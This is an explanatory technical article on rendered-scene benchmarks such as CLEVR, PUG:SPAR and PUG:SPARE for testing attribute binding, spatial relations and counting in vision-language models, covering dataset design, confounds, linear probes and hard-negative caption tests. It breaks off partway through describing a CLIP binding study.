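# Rendered scenes for testing spatial relations, counting and attribute binding in vision-language models

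## What rendered scenes test, and in which models

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both images and text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search image collections and ask questions about pictures. Many VLMs make mistakes on scenes with only a few simple objects, for instance by giving one object's colour to another. To find out why, researchers test them on rendered scenes, which are images that 3D software computes from a full description of the objects, the camera and the light. Whoever writes the description knows exactly what the image contains and can change any part of it. Two commonly used sets are CLEVR, which shows plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, and *PUG* (2023), which uses a video-game engine to render objects and animals in realistic surroundings.

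One rendered image might show a red cube beside a blue sphere, and another a blue cube beside a red sphere. Both images contain the same concepts (red, blue, cube and sphere), so a list of those concepts isn't enough to tell them apart. A bag-of-words representation holds only such a list. It records which concepts are present but not how they combine.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the difference with two rows of ones and zeros. A scene's feature code has one entry per feature, and its object code has one entry per possible object. Both images have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1) for red, blue, cube and sphere. With the objects in the order red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere, the first image has the object code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 1, 0). The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. If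 the number of objects is open, seven object codes fit the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). With seven colours and seven shapes, all of them present, the features leave 47.73 bits of uncertainty about the objects in the paper's dataset, about as much as a choice among 200 trillion equally likely alternatives.

### Binding, relation and count

Attribute binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object, not just which attributes and objects are present. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, test this in two parts. A model recognises concepts if it scores every concept in the scene above every absent one. For the first image, "red" and "blue" must both score higher than "green". A model recognises objects if it scores every object in the scene above every absent combination, so "red cube" and "blue sphere" must both score higher than "blue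 cube". Binding requires passing both parts. A bag-of-words representation can pass the first part perfectly, but it has no information about which attributes go together, which the second part requires.

People also make binding errors when they have to answer quickly. For example, they may report a red square in a display that contains a green square and a red circle (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*). Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction.

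A spatial relation is how one object is positioned relative to another, such as left of or behind it. Researchers often write it as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) uses three shapes and four relations, giving 24 triples. Two triples describe each arrangement, because "cube left of sphere" and "sphere right of cube" state the same fact. Swapping only the shapes in a true triple makes it false, even though it still contains the same words.

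A count is the number of objects in the scene, or of those that fit a description such as "blue sphere".

A model can have some of these three abilities and lack others. Suppose a scene has a red cube on the left and two identical blue spheres to the right of it. A model that stored only the set {red cube, blue sphere} would give the cube's colour correctly, but it could not determine whether the cube is left or right of the spheres, or how many spheres there are. Another model might store the shapes in order from left to right (cube, sphere, sphere) and the colours in a separate list. It would get the relation and the number of spheres right but could not determine the cube's colour. A third might store only the total number of objects.

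The identical spheres also show that the abilities depend on one another. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, no two objects may have exactly the same features, and in practice location often distinguishes objects that are otherwise alike. Test questions can also combine the abilities, so *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts its questions into levels. Answering "What color is the leftmost car?" requires using a position to find an attribute, and "Where is the red car?" requires the reverse. "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" requires a binding, then a relation, then a second binding, so a wrong answer to that question alone does not reveal which step failed.

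### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a caption match. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, and it works as follows:

1. An image encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a vector, its patch token. Successive layers let these tokens exchange information.
2. The encoder condenses the result into a single vector for the whole image, usually by way of an extra summary token.
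3. A separate text encoder turns the caption into one vector of the same length, without any access to the image.
4. The match score is the cosine similarity of the image vector u and the text vector v, that is, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training raises this score for matching images and captions and lowers it for mismatched ones. To test binding, researchers give the model the true caption and a hard negative, a false caption that uses the same words but swaps attributes or positions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives the example of "red cube and blue sphere" against "blue cube and red sphere". A model that binds across image and text scores the true caption higher, while one that treats both as unordered collections of concepts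 gives the two captions nearly the same score.

A generative VLM answers in text. Its vision encoder also produces patch tokens, but the model does not reduce them to one vector. A connector, often a small network, converts them into vectors of the kind that a language model takes as input. The language model processes these together with the words of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can draw on much more visual information than a contrastive model, which compares a single image vector with the caption and computes that vector before any question arrives. For example, an encoder that cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 by 14 pixel squares produces 256 patch tokens.

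The two-caption test also applies to generative models. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the model an image i and a caption t₁, t₂, …, tₘ, and compute the probability the model assigns to each token given the image and the preceding tokens. The product of these probabilities is P(t | i), the probability that the model would generate this caption for this image. Lin and colleagues use an average over the caption's tokens as the match score. Some models, including BLIP, which their experiments rely on, have both a contrastive score and a generative one, and the two can rank the same pair of captions differently.

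### Linear probes and activation patching

Besides checking a model's answers, researchers can use two techniques to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed. To test whether CLIP's image vector contains a cube's colour, Koishigarina and colleagues compute the vector for many two-object scenes, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and train a classifier to name the cube's colour. For each colour, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and it picks the colour with the highest sum. The researchers put each pairing of colour and shape into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorising pairings doesn't help the probe on the test set. With eight colours, random guessing is right one time in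 eight, but a probe that could detect only which two colours are in the image, and not which object has which, would be right about half the time. Only accuracy well above half is therefore evidence of binding. Even then, the probe shows that the vector contains the information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of them with activations from another input and check whether the answer changes. With the two images from the beginning, the experimenter first shows a generative VLM the red cube and blue sphere, asks for the cube's colour and saves the activations. The experimenter then shows it the blue cube and red sphere and asks the same question, but at one layer replaces the activations of the patch tokens covering the cube with the saved ones. If the answer switches from "blue"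 to "red", the model used the colour information in those tokens at that layer. If it stays "blue", the model got the colour from somewhere else or had already copied it to other tokens in an earlier layer.

Much of this work began with text. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) recounts that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) intervened on the activations of language models and found that a shared identifier links an entity to its attribute. Later work applied the analysis to VLMs, using images of synthetic shapes. Many such studies use flat drawn shapes rather than 3D renderings, which matters when comparing their results with those on CLEVR or PUG.

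### Why photographs serve badly

Photographs show objects with their usual companions and surroundings. If a model fails to recognise an elephant in a museum, the cause may be the elephant or the museum. *PUG* argues that *NICO++*, a collection of real images for testing models in new contexts, cannot show which, because the background is different in every picture. PUG places the same 3D elephant on a road and in a museum, so a failure in only one of them must come from the background. Probes also need a known and complete set of objects and attributes in many combinations, which photographs rarely provide. Questions about photographs also follow patterns. Lin and colleagues note that in one well-known set, the answer to "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

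*Winoground* (2022) tries to avoid such regularities through careful selection. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model earns the group score for an item only if it gives the higher score to the right caption for each image and to the right image for each caption. Random scores would pass one item in six on average.

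Many Winoground items test other things besides composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 items and found 171 without any extra complication. In 38 items the decisive detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to make out, and CLIP's group score on these is zero. One item requires the model to read the French words for hot and cold, and another to know that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not. In some items, a caption judged against each image separately fits both, or fits neither well, so even a perfect judge could score zero.

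Some *Winoground* items may be too hard for people, as PUG notes, but they are a minority. The estimated human group score is 85.5 on the whole set and 41.18 on the items tagged "pragmatics", which call for a non-literal reading. The flawed items also don't explain the failures of contrastive models. SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model, gets a group score of 10.75 on the full set and 11.70 on the 171 clean items in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), both below chance.

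The scoring rule accounts for more of it. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, require only that the two correct pairs have a higher total score than the two wrong ones: s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁. Under this rule, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rises from 69.75 to 91.38, and an older SigLIP model from 10.25 to 67. But chance also rises, from one in six to one in two, and the rule assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image. The 91.38 is therefore not directly comparable with the human score of 85.5, although Zhu and colleagues show that further training on the matched test pairs can turn success under the looser rule into success under the strict one. The two rules give the same result for a test with one image and several captions.

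*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) because Winoground's 400 items are spread over too many linguistic phenomena to support firm conclusions about any one of them. ARO is much larger. It pairs each photograph with two captions for relations and attributes, or five for word order, and only one caption is true (*The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, 2023).

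The false captions are often absurd, however. PUG gives the case of a horse eating grass, where the alternative is "the grass eating the horse". Nobody needs the picture to choose. Lin and colleagues measured how far this goes by giving BLIP random noise in place of the photographs:

| Model and input | Relation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, with the photograph | 59.0 | 62.0 |
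| OPT, a pure language model | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| BLIP, with noise for an image | 87.6 | 80.7 |

A model may therefore score high on ARO by favoring sentences that are normal English. CLIP's low scores are harder to explain this way, since a model that favored such sentences would have scored higher.

*SugarCrepe* (2023) replaced such captions with more sensible ones written by ChatGPT. That helped, but in Lin and colleagues' tests BLIP, given noise instead of an image, still scored between 70.9 and 77.1 on it, where chance is 50. The problem persists in newer benchmarks. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models only the text of benchmark questions and filtered out the questions they could answer. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) asks each question once without the image and once with it, then counts how often a model keeps its first answer when the image shows that answer is wrong.

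### Changing one factor at a time

Rendered scenes offer a more direct way to prevent models from guessing the answer from the caption alone. "Blue cube and red sphere" is as ordinary a phrase as "red cube and blue sphere", and the experimenter can render both scenes equally often, so the wording doesn't reveal which scene is shown. The experimenter can also set each property of the scene independently, such as colour, position or number of objects. To test binding, the experimenter renders a scene, then renders it again with the two colours swapped and the same camera, light, shapes and positions. If the model's answer about the cube doesn't change accordingly, a difference in clutter or background can't explain the error, because only the colours changed. To test spatial relations, the experimenter swaps the objects' positions and keeps their colours, and to test counting, adds an object.

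The same reasoning applies to the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the image fixed and changes only "left" to "right" in the question "What object is left of the blue square?", so any difference in the activations comes from that word.

A single comparison is not enough, because a model that cannot recognise a camel will also fail to say where the camel is. PUG's test for VLMs therefore starts with the background, then adds a single animal, that animal's position, two animals, their positions and finally their textures. If a model names an elephant and a camel separately but fails when both appear, it has a problem with several objects at once. If it names both but mixes up left and right, the problem is more likely to be the spatial relation.

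All of this depends on the factors varying independently. If blue objects are always on the left, a model can answer a question about colour from position alone, and the rendered scenes have the same fault that made photographs hard to use.

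## How CLEVR and game-engine scenes are built

The program that generates the scenes determines whether the factors vary independently. CLEVR's generator is the older and simpler of the two main ones. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built it for *CLEVR* to test whether question-answering systems reason about an image or exploit accidental cues. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. The full dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions.

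### From scene graph to image

A CLEVR scene begins as a scene graph, a data structure with one node per object. Each node records the object's attributes and its position on the ground, and the links between nodes record spatial relations. The generator has only a few values to choose from:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Shape | cube, sphere, cylinder |
| Size | small, large |
| Material | shiny "metal", matte "rubber" |
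| Colour | gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan, yellow |
| Spatial relation | left, right, behind, in front |
| Number of objects | three to ten |

CLEVR objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The generator picks the objects and their positions at random, and Blender, a 3D modelling program, renders the scene.

The generator places objects so that no two intersect and each is at least partly visible. It also keeps a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two objects in the image. Without that margin, whether one object was "left of" another could depend on a few pixels. The generator also shifts the camera and lights slightly at random for each image.

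Words such as "behind" depend on viewpoint and context, and Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that matched ordinary usage, so they chose a geometric definition. They projected the camera's viewing direction onto the ground to get a vector b. An object at position p₁ is behind an object at position p₂ if (p₁ − p₂)·b > 0, that is, if it lies further along b. The other three relations have similar definitions.

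This rule is unambiguous, but it also gives an answer in cases where people would hesitate. For example, a sphere at the far right of the image counts as behind a cube at the far left if it is even slightly further from the camera. A VLM that learned "behind" from ordinary captions may use the word more narrowly, so some of its errors on these questions could come from this difference in meaning.

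### From scene graph to question

Each CLEVR question has a functional program, a series of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. Suppose a scene contains a gray sphere with a brown cube to its left and a red cube to its right. The program for "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" works as follows:

1. Take all the objects in the scene and keep the spheres.
2. Check that exactly one object is left, the gray sphere.
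3. Find every object to the right of it.
4. Keep the cubes among these, and check again that exactly one is left.
5. Return its colour, which is red.

Nobody has to look at the image to label the correct answer. The program also shows which abilities a question requires, in this case spatial relations and attribute binding. Counting questions end with a different operation. For "How many red things are there?", the program selects the red objects and counts them.

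CLEVR's questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and about four ways of wording it. The templates have slots for values such as a colour or a material, and many ways of filling them produce useless questions. If two cubes stand to the right of the sphere, a question about "the cube to the right of the sphere" has no single answer, and Johnson and colleagues call it ill-posed. If the scene has only one cube, the question is degenerate, because a model can find the cube while ignoring the sphere. A template can have up to 19 slots, so trying values at random would take far too long. Instead, the generator fills the slots one at a time and uses the scene graph to rule out invalid combinations early. For example, it never generates a question about what is to the right of the sphere in a scene without spheres. It then rejects some of the remaining questions so that the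 possible answers within each family are about equally common.

To check this balancing, Johnson and colleagues trained a network that reads the question but never sees the image. It answers about 12.5% of colour questions correctly, which is chance for eight colours. On questions about whether an object exists, it reaches 60%, where chance is 50%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the length of the description may help the network guess, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube". On counting questions, the network reaches 42%. The answers range from zero to ten, but small numbers are common because the scenes have only three to ten objects and the questions ask about some of them. For counting scores on the original CLEVR questions, 42% is therefore a better baseline than one in eleven.

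Some questions about relations also have a shortcut. One asks for the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. If the front half of the image contains only one purple cube, a model can find it without knowing where the sphere is. Johnson and colleagues detect such questions by changing the relation from "in front of the sphere" to "in the front half of the image" and running the program again. If the answer stays the same, the question requires only absolute position. Their best model did significantly worse on attribute questions when they excluded such questions.

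Researchers can use the scenes and questions separately. The project's download page, *CLEVR* (2017), provides the scene graphs and programs for the training and validation images. Giving a system the scene graph instead of the image removes vision from the task, so any remaining errors come from the reasoning.

Koishigarina and colleagues kept the renderer and replaced the questions with captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". Their two-object scenes always contain two different shapes. With three possible pairs of shapes and eight colours for each object, there are 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 combinations. They rendered 5,000 images of these scenes, with random positions, sizes and materials, and another 5,000 for each number of objects from three to ten. In 24 of the 192 combinations, the two objects share a colour. Swapping the colours then changes nothing, so only the other 168 can be used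 to test binding with a swapped caption.

### Holding out colours and shapes with CoGenT

A model can name the colour of a cube correctly because it sees the colour, or because it has learned which colours cubes usually have. To tell these apart, Johnson and colleagues made a second version of CLEVR, the Compositional Generalization Test or CoGenT, with two conditions:

| Condition | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
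|---|---|---|---|
| A | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| B | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

Researchers train a model on condition A and test it on both A and B. The training images include every colour and every shape, but only 16 of the 24 combinations. They contain no red cubes, for instance, although they contain red cylinders, red spheres and cubes of other colours. If the model represents colour separately from shape, it should do about as well on B as on A.

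The spheres are a control because they have the same colours in both conditions. If accuracy drops on cubes and cylinders but not on spheres, the new combinations of shape and colour are probably the cause. The 2016 models showed this pattern. The best model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51% when naming the colours of cubes and cylinders, but only from 90% to 81% when naming their materials, because condition A has cubes and cylinders in both materials.

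This design requires control over the training data. CLIP and most generative VLMs learned from huge collections of web images, which almost certainly include red cubes, so condition B is not new to them. CoGenT can still test a component that a researcher adds to one of these models and trains only on condition A, such as a linear probe or a new connector.

### From a game engine to a photorealistic image

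CLEVR's plain shapes make the images easy to control, but they look very different from the photographs on which VLMs are trained. *PUG*, short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, comes from researchers at Meta who wanted similar control over more realistic images. They used the Unreal Engine, software for making video games and films, in the following steps:

1. They collected assets, which are finished 3D models of objects and surroundings. They bought some from the marketplace of Epic Games, the engine's developer, and took others from Sketchfab, a site for sharing 3D models.
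2. They imported these into the Unreal editor and built an environment in which a script can change the objects, their positions, their textures and the background.
3. They compiled the environment into a Linux program that runs on ordinary GPU servers and waits for instructions over a network connection.
4. A researcher describes a scene in a configuration file, and a Python library called TorchMultiverse sends the settings to the program.
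5. The program changes the scene accordingly, freezes it and sends back an image.

A 512 by 512 pixel image takes about one second to render on a V100, a GPU from 2017. With 64 GPUs in parallel, the Meta researchers rendered a set of more than 200,000 images in about an hour. Each set comes with a file that lists the settings used for each image.

In a game engine, the settings determine the scene. Text-to-image generators could also produce realistic scenes, and without any 3D models, but PUG points out that they often ignore part of the prompt. An image generated from "a blue elephant and a red camel" may show two blue animals. The label would then give the wrong color for the camel, and a binding test needs each animal's color to be labeled correctly.

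### PUG:SPAR and its six caption tasks

The PUG set for testing VLMs is PUG:SPAR, which stands for Scene, Position, Attribute and Relation. It has 43,560 images made from these factors:

- 10 backgrounds, including a desert, an ocean floor, a boxing ring and a museum
- 32 animals, from goldfish to rhinoceros
- four positions in two pairs, left and right or bottom and top
- four added textures in two pairs, blue and red or grass and stone, besides the animals' natural look

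Each image shows the background alone, one animal, or two animals. The total number of images fits a scheme in which each of two positions holds one of the 32 animals or stays empty, which gives 33 × 33 combinations. There appear to be four settings: natural animals left and right, natural animals bottom and top, blue and red animals left and right, and grass and stone animals left and right. With ten backgrounds, that makes 10 × 4 × 33 × 33 = 43,560 images.

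In the main test, the model has to pick the right caption for an image out of all the captions for that task. The six tasks become harder step by step:

| Task | What the caption must get right | Number of captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | background | 10 |
| 2 | background and one animal | 320 |
| 3 | the same, plus the animal's position | 640 |
| 4 | background and two animals | 5,120 |
| 5 | the same, plus both animals' positions | 10,240 |
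| 6 | background, two animals and their textures | not stated |

Later tasks are harder partly because they have more captions to choose from. Random guessing is right one time in 10 on the first task and one time in 10,240 on the fifth, so a lower score on a later task isn't enough to show a specific weakness.

Comparing neighbouring tasks is more informative. Suppose a model picks the right animal and background in 80% of single-animal images but cannot distinguish left from right. In the third task, every caption has a counterpart that differs only in position, so the model would choose between the two at random and score about 40%. A score near half that of the previous task therefore suggests that the model recognises the animal but guesses its position.

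PUG also includes a version in which the model chooses between the true caption and a single hard negative, so random guessing is right half the time, however many animals and backgrounds the set contains. Most of the contrastive models tested in PUG score only slightly above 50%.

### The link between texture and position

PUG:SPAR has one gap in its design. Its documentation describes the set as containing every combination of the factors, except that the blue or grass animal is always on the left. The red or stone animal is therefore always on the right:

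| Textures in the image | Animal on the left | Animal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and red | blue | red |
| Grass and stone | grass | stone |

A linear probe that has to name the elephant's texture in an image of an elephant and a camel is meant to detect which texture belongs to the elephant. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that the probe could get every image right without that information. It could first determine whether the image contains blue and red or grass and stone, which even a bag-of-words representation records, and then whether the elephant is on the left or the right. For example, if the image contains blue and red and the elephant is on the left, the elephant must be blue.

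The shortcut still requires more than a bag-of-words representation, because the probe needs information about which animal is on which side. High accuracy on PUG:SPAR therefore shows that the model links the animal to its texture or its position, but doesn't show which.

Researchers also cannot use PUG:SPAR to change only the textures. To turn a blue elephant and a red camel into a red elephant and a blue camel, they have to use an image in which the animals have also switched sides. If a model's activations differ between the two images, the cause may be the textures or the positions.

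The problem is most serious when researchers train a probe or fine-tune a model on the images, because either can learn from thousands of examples that blue means left. A pretrained model that only scores captions has had no chance to learn this rule from PUG:SPAR.

Koishigarina and colleagues removed the link in a new set, PUG:SPARE, also rendered in the Unreal Engine. It has 12 animals, 8 colours and 4 backgrounds. Every image shows two different animals in two different colours, which gives 12 × 11 × 8 × 7 / 2 = 3,696 combinations. Either animal can be on the left, and the left one can be nearer to the camera, further away or at the same distance. Each combination appears in 2 × 3 arrangements on 4 backgrounds, or 24 images, for a total of 88,704 images.

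For example, a red zebra and a blue lion appear together in 24 images, with the zebra on the left in 12 and on the right in 12. The same is true of a blue zebra and a red lion. If an image contains red and blue and the zebra is on the left, the zebra is now equally likely to be either colour, whereas in PUG:SPAR the same information determined its colour. A probe that relied on that shortcut would be right half the time.

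The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues in fact remain accurate on PUG:SPARE, so the shortcut was not the main reason for their success on PUG:SPAR. A small difference between the two scores would be hard to interpret, however, because the sets differ in more than the link between texture and position:

| | PUG:SPAR, two textured animals | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 32 | 12 |
| Textures or colours | 4, in two fixed pairs | 8, in any pair |
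| Backgrounds | 10 | 4 |
| Arrangements of each combination | 1 | 6 |
| Images | 19,840 | 88,704 |

A researcher could measure the shortcut more cleanly using PUG:SPARE alone. They could train one probe on all the images and another on a subset in which certain colours are always on the left, then test both on images with those colours on the right.

### Other ways to render scenes

ThreeDWorld is a simulator built on Unity, another game engine. Researchers can set up scenes through a programming interface without having to work with the engine itself. One team used it to make SyVIC, a set of captioned scenes for training VLMs. According to *PUG*, the simulator is hard for outsiders to extend because its core is closed source. The PUG team preferred to work directly in Unreal, where they could also use the many models artists have made for video games.

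Collections of 3D models offer more variety than 32 animals. PUG cites Objaverse, a large library of annotated 3D objects, for its Sketchfab models. But the quality of the Sketchfab models varies significantly, according to PUG's documentation, which describes the animals as clean and easy to identify.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), another study from Meta, still uses CLEVR's renderer. It adds shapes such as crosses and pentagons, and uses the scenes to train models as well as to test them. Each scene comes with a caption, questions with answers, and an example for learning to draw the image from text. The researchers then remove one concept, such as "yellow", "sphere" or "four or more objects", from either the drawing examples or the captions and questions. They filter the text for the word and, for most concepts, check the result against the renderer's record of the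 scene.

The researchers compare the resulting model with one trained on the concept in both kinds of data and one trained without it. The model that had learned to recognise yellow objects could not draw them. CoGenT removes combinations such as "red cube" but keeps other red objects and other cubes, whereas this design removes a whole concept from one kind of training. The control is limited because the study by default uses a vision encoder already trained on real images, which may represent "yellow" even if the new training data do not include it.

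### Rules for designing a set

The first rule is to cross the factors fully, so that every combination of values appears. PUG:Animals, a set for testing whether image classifiers cope with new backgrounds and textures, does this with 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Each new factor multiplies the number of images. PUG:ImageNet, which has 724 objects and also varies their orientation and the light, changes only one factor at a time and needs 88,328 images. Crossing all its factors would have taken more than six billion images, or about 200 years on one GPU at one second per image.

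Changing one factor at a time shows the effect of each factor alone, but not their combined effect. A model may recognise a tilted chair and a dimly lit chair but fail on a chair that is both. This is a serious limitation for testing binding, which depends on whether a model handles combinations. It is usually better to use fewer values for each factor and render every combination. The design of PUG:SPARE would have needed 1,666,560 images with the 32 animals and 10 backgrounds of PUG:SPAR, and using fewer of both made it feasible.

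CLEVR takes a third approach and draws every factor at random. This makes the factors independent on average, but in a small sample some combinations will be more common than others by chance. Koishigarina and colleagues' 5,000 two-object images contain only about 26 of each combination, so it's worth counting how often each one appears before training a probe.

Researchers who train on the images also need to hold out some combinations for the test, and their choice determines what the test shows. CoGenT holds out single objects, such as the red cube, while Koishigarina and colleagues hold out whole scenes. They put 154 of the 192 combinations of two coloured objects into training, 19 into validation and 19 into the test. The test may include a red cube beside a blue sphere while the training images show red cubes beside other things. This makes their test less demanding than CoGenT, but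 a probe that names the cube's colour could hardly learn to answer "red" without red cubes in the training images.

Holding out an attribute value can also create a confound. Suppose each object's colour is drawn at random from eight, and a researcher removes every scene with a yellow object. This keeps about 67% of scenes with three objects, or (7/8)³, but only 26% of scenes with ten, or (7/8)¹⁰, so the remaining scenes contain fewer objects on average. Drawing the same number of scenes for each object count after filtering would correct this.

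A model can use an object's position to guess both attributes and relations. PUG:SPARE separates position from attribute by rendering every combination in every arrangement. Separating a relation from absolute position is harder. Suppose two objects have random, independent horizontal positions, and a model looks only at the first. It answers "left of" if that object is in the left half of the image and "right of" otherwise. It will be right 75% of the time, because the rule always works when the objects are in different halves, which happens in half of the images, and works half the time when they are in the same half.

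To keep a model from answering based on just one object's position in the picture, researchers can test only scenes with both objects in the same half, and vary which half. They can also follow Johnson and colleagues in discarding every question whose answer stays the same when an absolute position replaces the relation. PUG:SPAR does neither, and its two-animal captions describe one animal as on the left and the other as on the right, so knowing where one of them is in the picture is enough to choose the correct caption.

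The last rule is to control how much of each object is visible and how large it appears. CLEVR guarantees only that every object is partly visible, and PUG's scenes were not explicitly filtered for occlusion, according to its documentation. If a model miscounts a scene in which one sphere is almost hidden behind another, it may have failed to detect the hidden sphere rather than failed to count. Since the renderer can record which object each pixel belongs to, researchers can calculate how much of each object is visible and exclude scenes where any object falls below a threshold.

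Apparent size depends on distance as well as on the size setting. An object of height H at distance Z appears with a height proportional to H/Z, so one that is twice as tall and twice as far away looks equally tall. A "large" CLEVR cube at the back can therefore look no bigger than a "small" one at the front. If one kind of object were always nearer to the camera, a model could also identify it by its apparent size. PUG:SPARE avoids this by putting each animal in front equally often. The Sketchfab 3D models in PUG's training set come in very different sizes, so the researchers scale the longest side of each one to the same length and then vary the size at random.

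In counting tests, ten objects in the same frame stand closer together and hide more of one another than three do, so a model's accuracy may fall because of the crowding rather than the number. To separate the two effects, a researcher can render the same number of objects both close together and far apart, and compare scenes with different numbers of objects at the same spacing.

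## Attribute binding in image-caption matching

### Sums, pairs and products

The simplest bag-of-words representation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the scene. Call these vectors u_red, u_blue, u_cube and u_sphere. A red cube beside a blue sphere then has the representation

(u_red + u_cube) + (u_blue + u_sphere),

and a blue cube beside a red sphere has

(u_blue + u_cube) + (u_red + u_sphere).

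A sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped, so the two vectors are equal. No later step, whether a cosine similarity, a linear probe or a large network, can distinguish the scenes, because it receives the same input for both.

A contrastive model fails to bind attributes even if only one of its encoders adds up concepts without recording which colour goes with which shape. If the image encoder does this, two images with the same colours and shapes in swapped pairings get the same vector. The same caption then scores higher for both images, so the model matches one correctly and the other incorrectly. If the text encoder does it, the two captions get the same vector and tie for every image.

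One way to keep the scenes apart is to have a separate vector for each pair of attribute and object. The first scene becomes u_red-cube + u_blue-sphere and the second u_blue-cube + u_red-sphere, which are different sums. The drawback is the number of vectors. A sum of concepts needs A + N vectors for A attributes and N objects, while a code for pairs needs A × N. If objects vary in more than two ways, the numbers move apart quickly:

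| Set of objects | One vector per concept | One vector per object |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colour and shape | 11 | 24 |
| CLEVR, all four attributes | 15 | 96 |
| PUG:SPARE, animal and colour | 20 | 96 |
| Three attributes with 50 values each | 150 | 125,000 |

The last row is the largest case that Uselis and colleagues tested. It allows about 15 billion scenes with two objects, and their models had to represent each scene in a vector of 512 numbers. At most 512 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so the vectors for 125,000 objects must overlap. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) starts from the same mismatch in the real world, which has far more kinds of object, and far more attributes, than CLIP's vectors have dimensions. A code that learns every pair separately also has no vector for a purple cube if its training data contained none, even if the data included many other purple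 things and many other cubes.

Multiplying colour vectors by shape vectors can distinguish a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere from one with a blue cube and a red sphere, without a separate vector for every colour-shape pair. If red is (1, 2), blue is (3, 1), cube is (1, 2) and sphere is (2, 3), adding all four gives (7, 8) for both scenes. Multiplying each object's colour and shape vectors entry by entry, then adding the results, gives (1, 4) + (6, 3) = (7, 7) for the first scene and (3, 2) + (2, 6) = (5, 8) for the second. The same rule produces a vector for a pair that has never occurred before.

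### The hard-negative test

In the hard-negative test, a model chooses between the true caption and its swapped version. Guessing and a bag-of-words model both score about 50%. A model that solved a share p of the images and guessed on the rest would score p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 57% corresponds to solving about 14% of the images.

This only works if the two captions have the same words. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that only some parts of SugarCrepe, the benchmark with captions from ChatGPT, meet this condition. Its "swap" captions exchange two words, but its "replace" and "add" captions change what the picture is said to contain, which a plain sum of concepts can detect. In the "add" part, the false caption is also nearly always longer (only 35 pairs have captions of equal length), so a model could score well by choosing the shorter one.

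On rendered scenes, CLIP's accuracy is close to chance. Koishigarina and colleagues measured 0.56 on CLEVR, 0.51 on PUG:SPAR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE. Even the 0.56 may be chance. In one in eight combinations, the objects share a colour, which makes the two captions identical. If the test included these combinations and counted them as correct, guessing would score 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or 0.5625.

*PUG* ran the test on ten models from 2021 to 2023. They included several versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of it), BLIP, and NegCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on hard negatives. The captions had the form "a photo of an elephant textured with blue and a camel textured with red", followed by the background. These are the accuracies in percent:

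| Textures | Lowest of ten models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and red | 51.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Grass and stone | 49.9 | 54.7 | 57.3 |

Each row is based on nearly 10,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The small lead most of the models have over guessing is therefore probably real.

The PUG scores alone don't prove that the models fail at binding. The models varied a lot in how well they could name a single animal, and they were much worse with two. Cubes and spheres isolate binding better because CLIP recognises them easily.

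### CLIP on cubes, spheres and cylinders

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, rendered three sets of CLEVR-like images in Blender. Each image comes with one true label and four false ones, so guessing is right 20% of the time:

- In the single-object set, an image of a blue cube might have false labels such as "yellow sphere" and "gray cube".
- In the two-object set, the shapes and the colours always differ. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the true label might be "red cube". It competes with "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and with two random labels.
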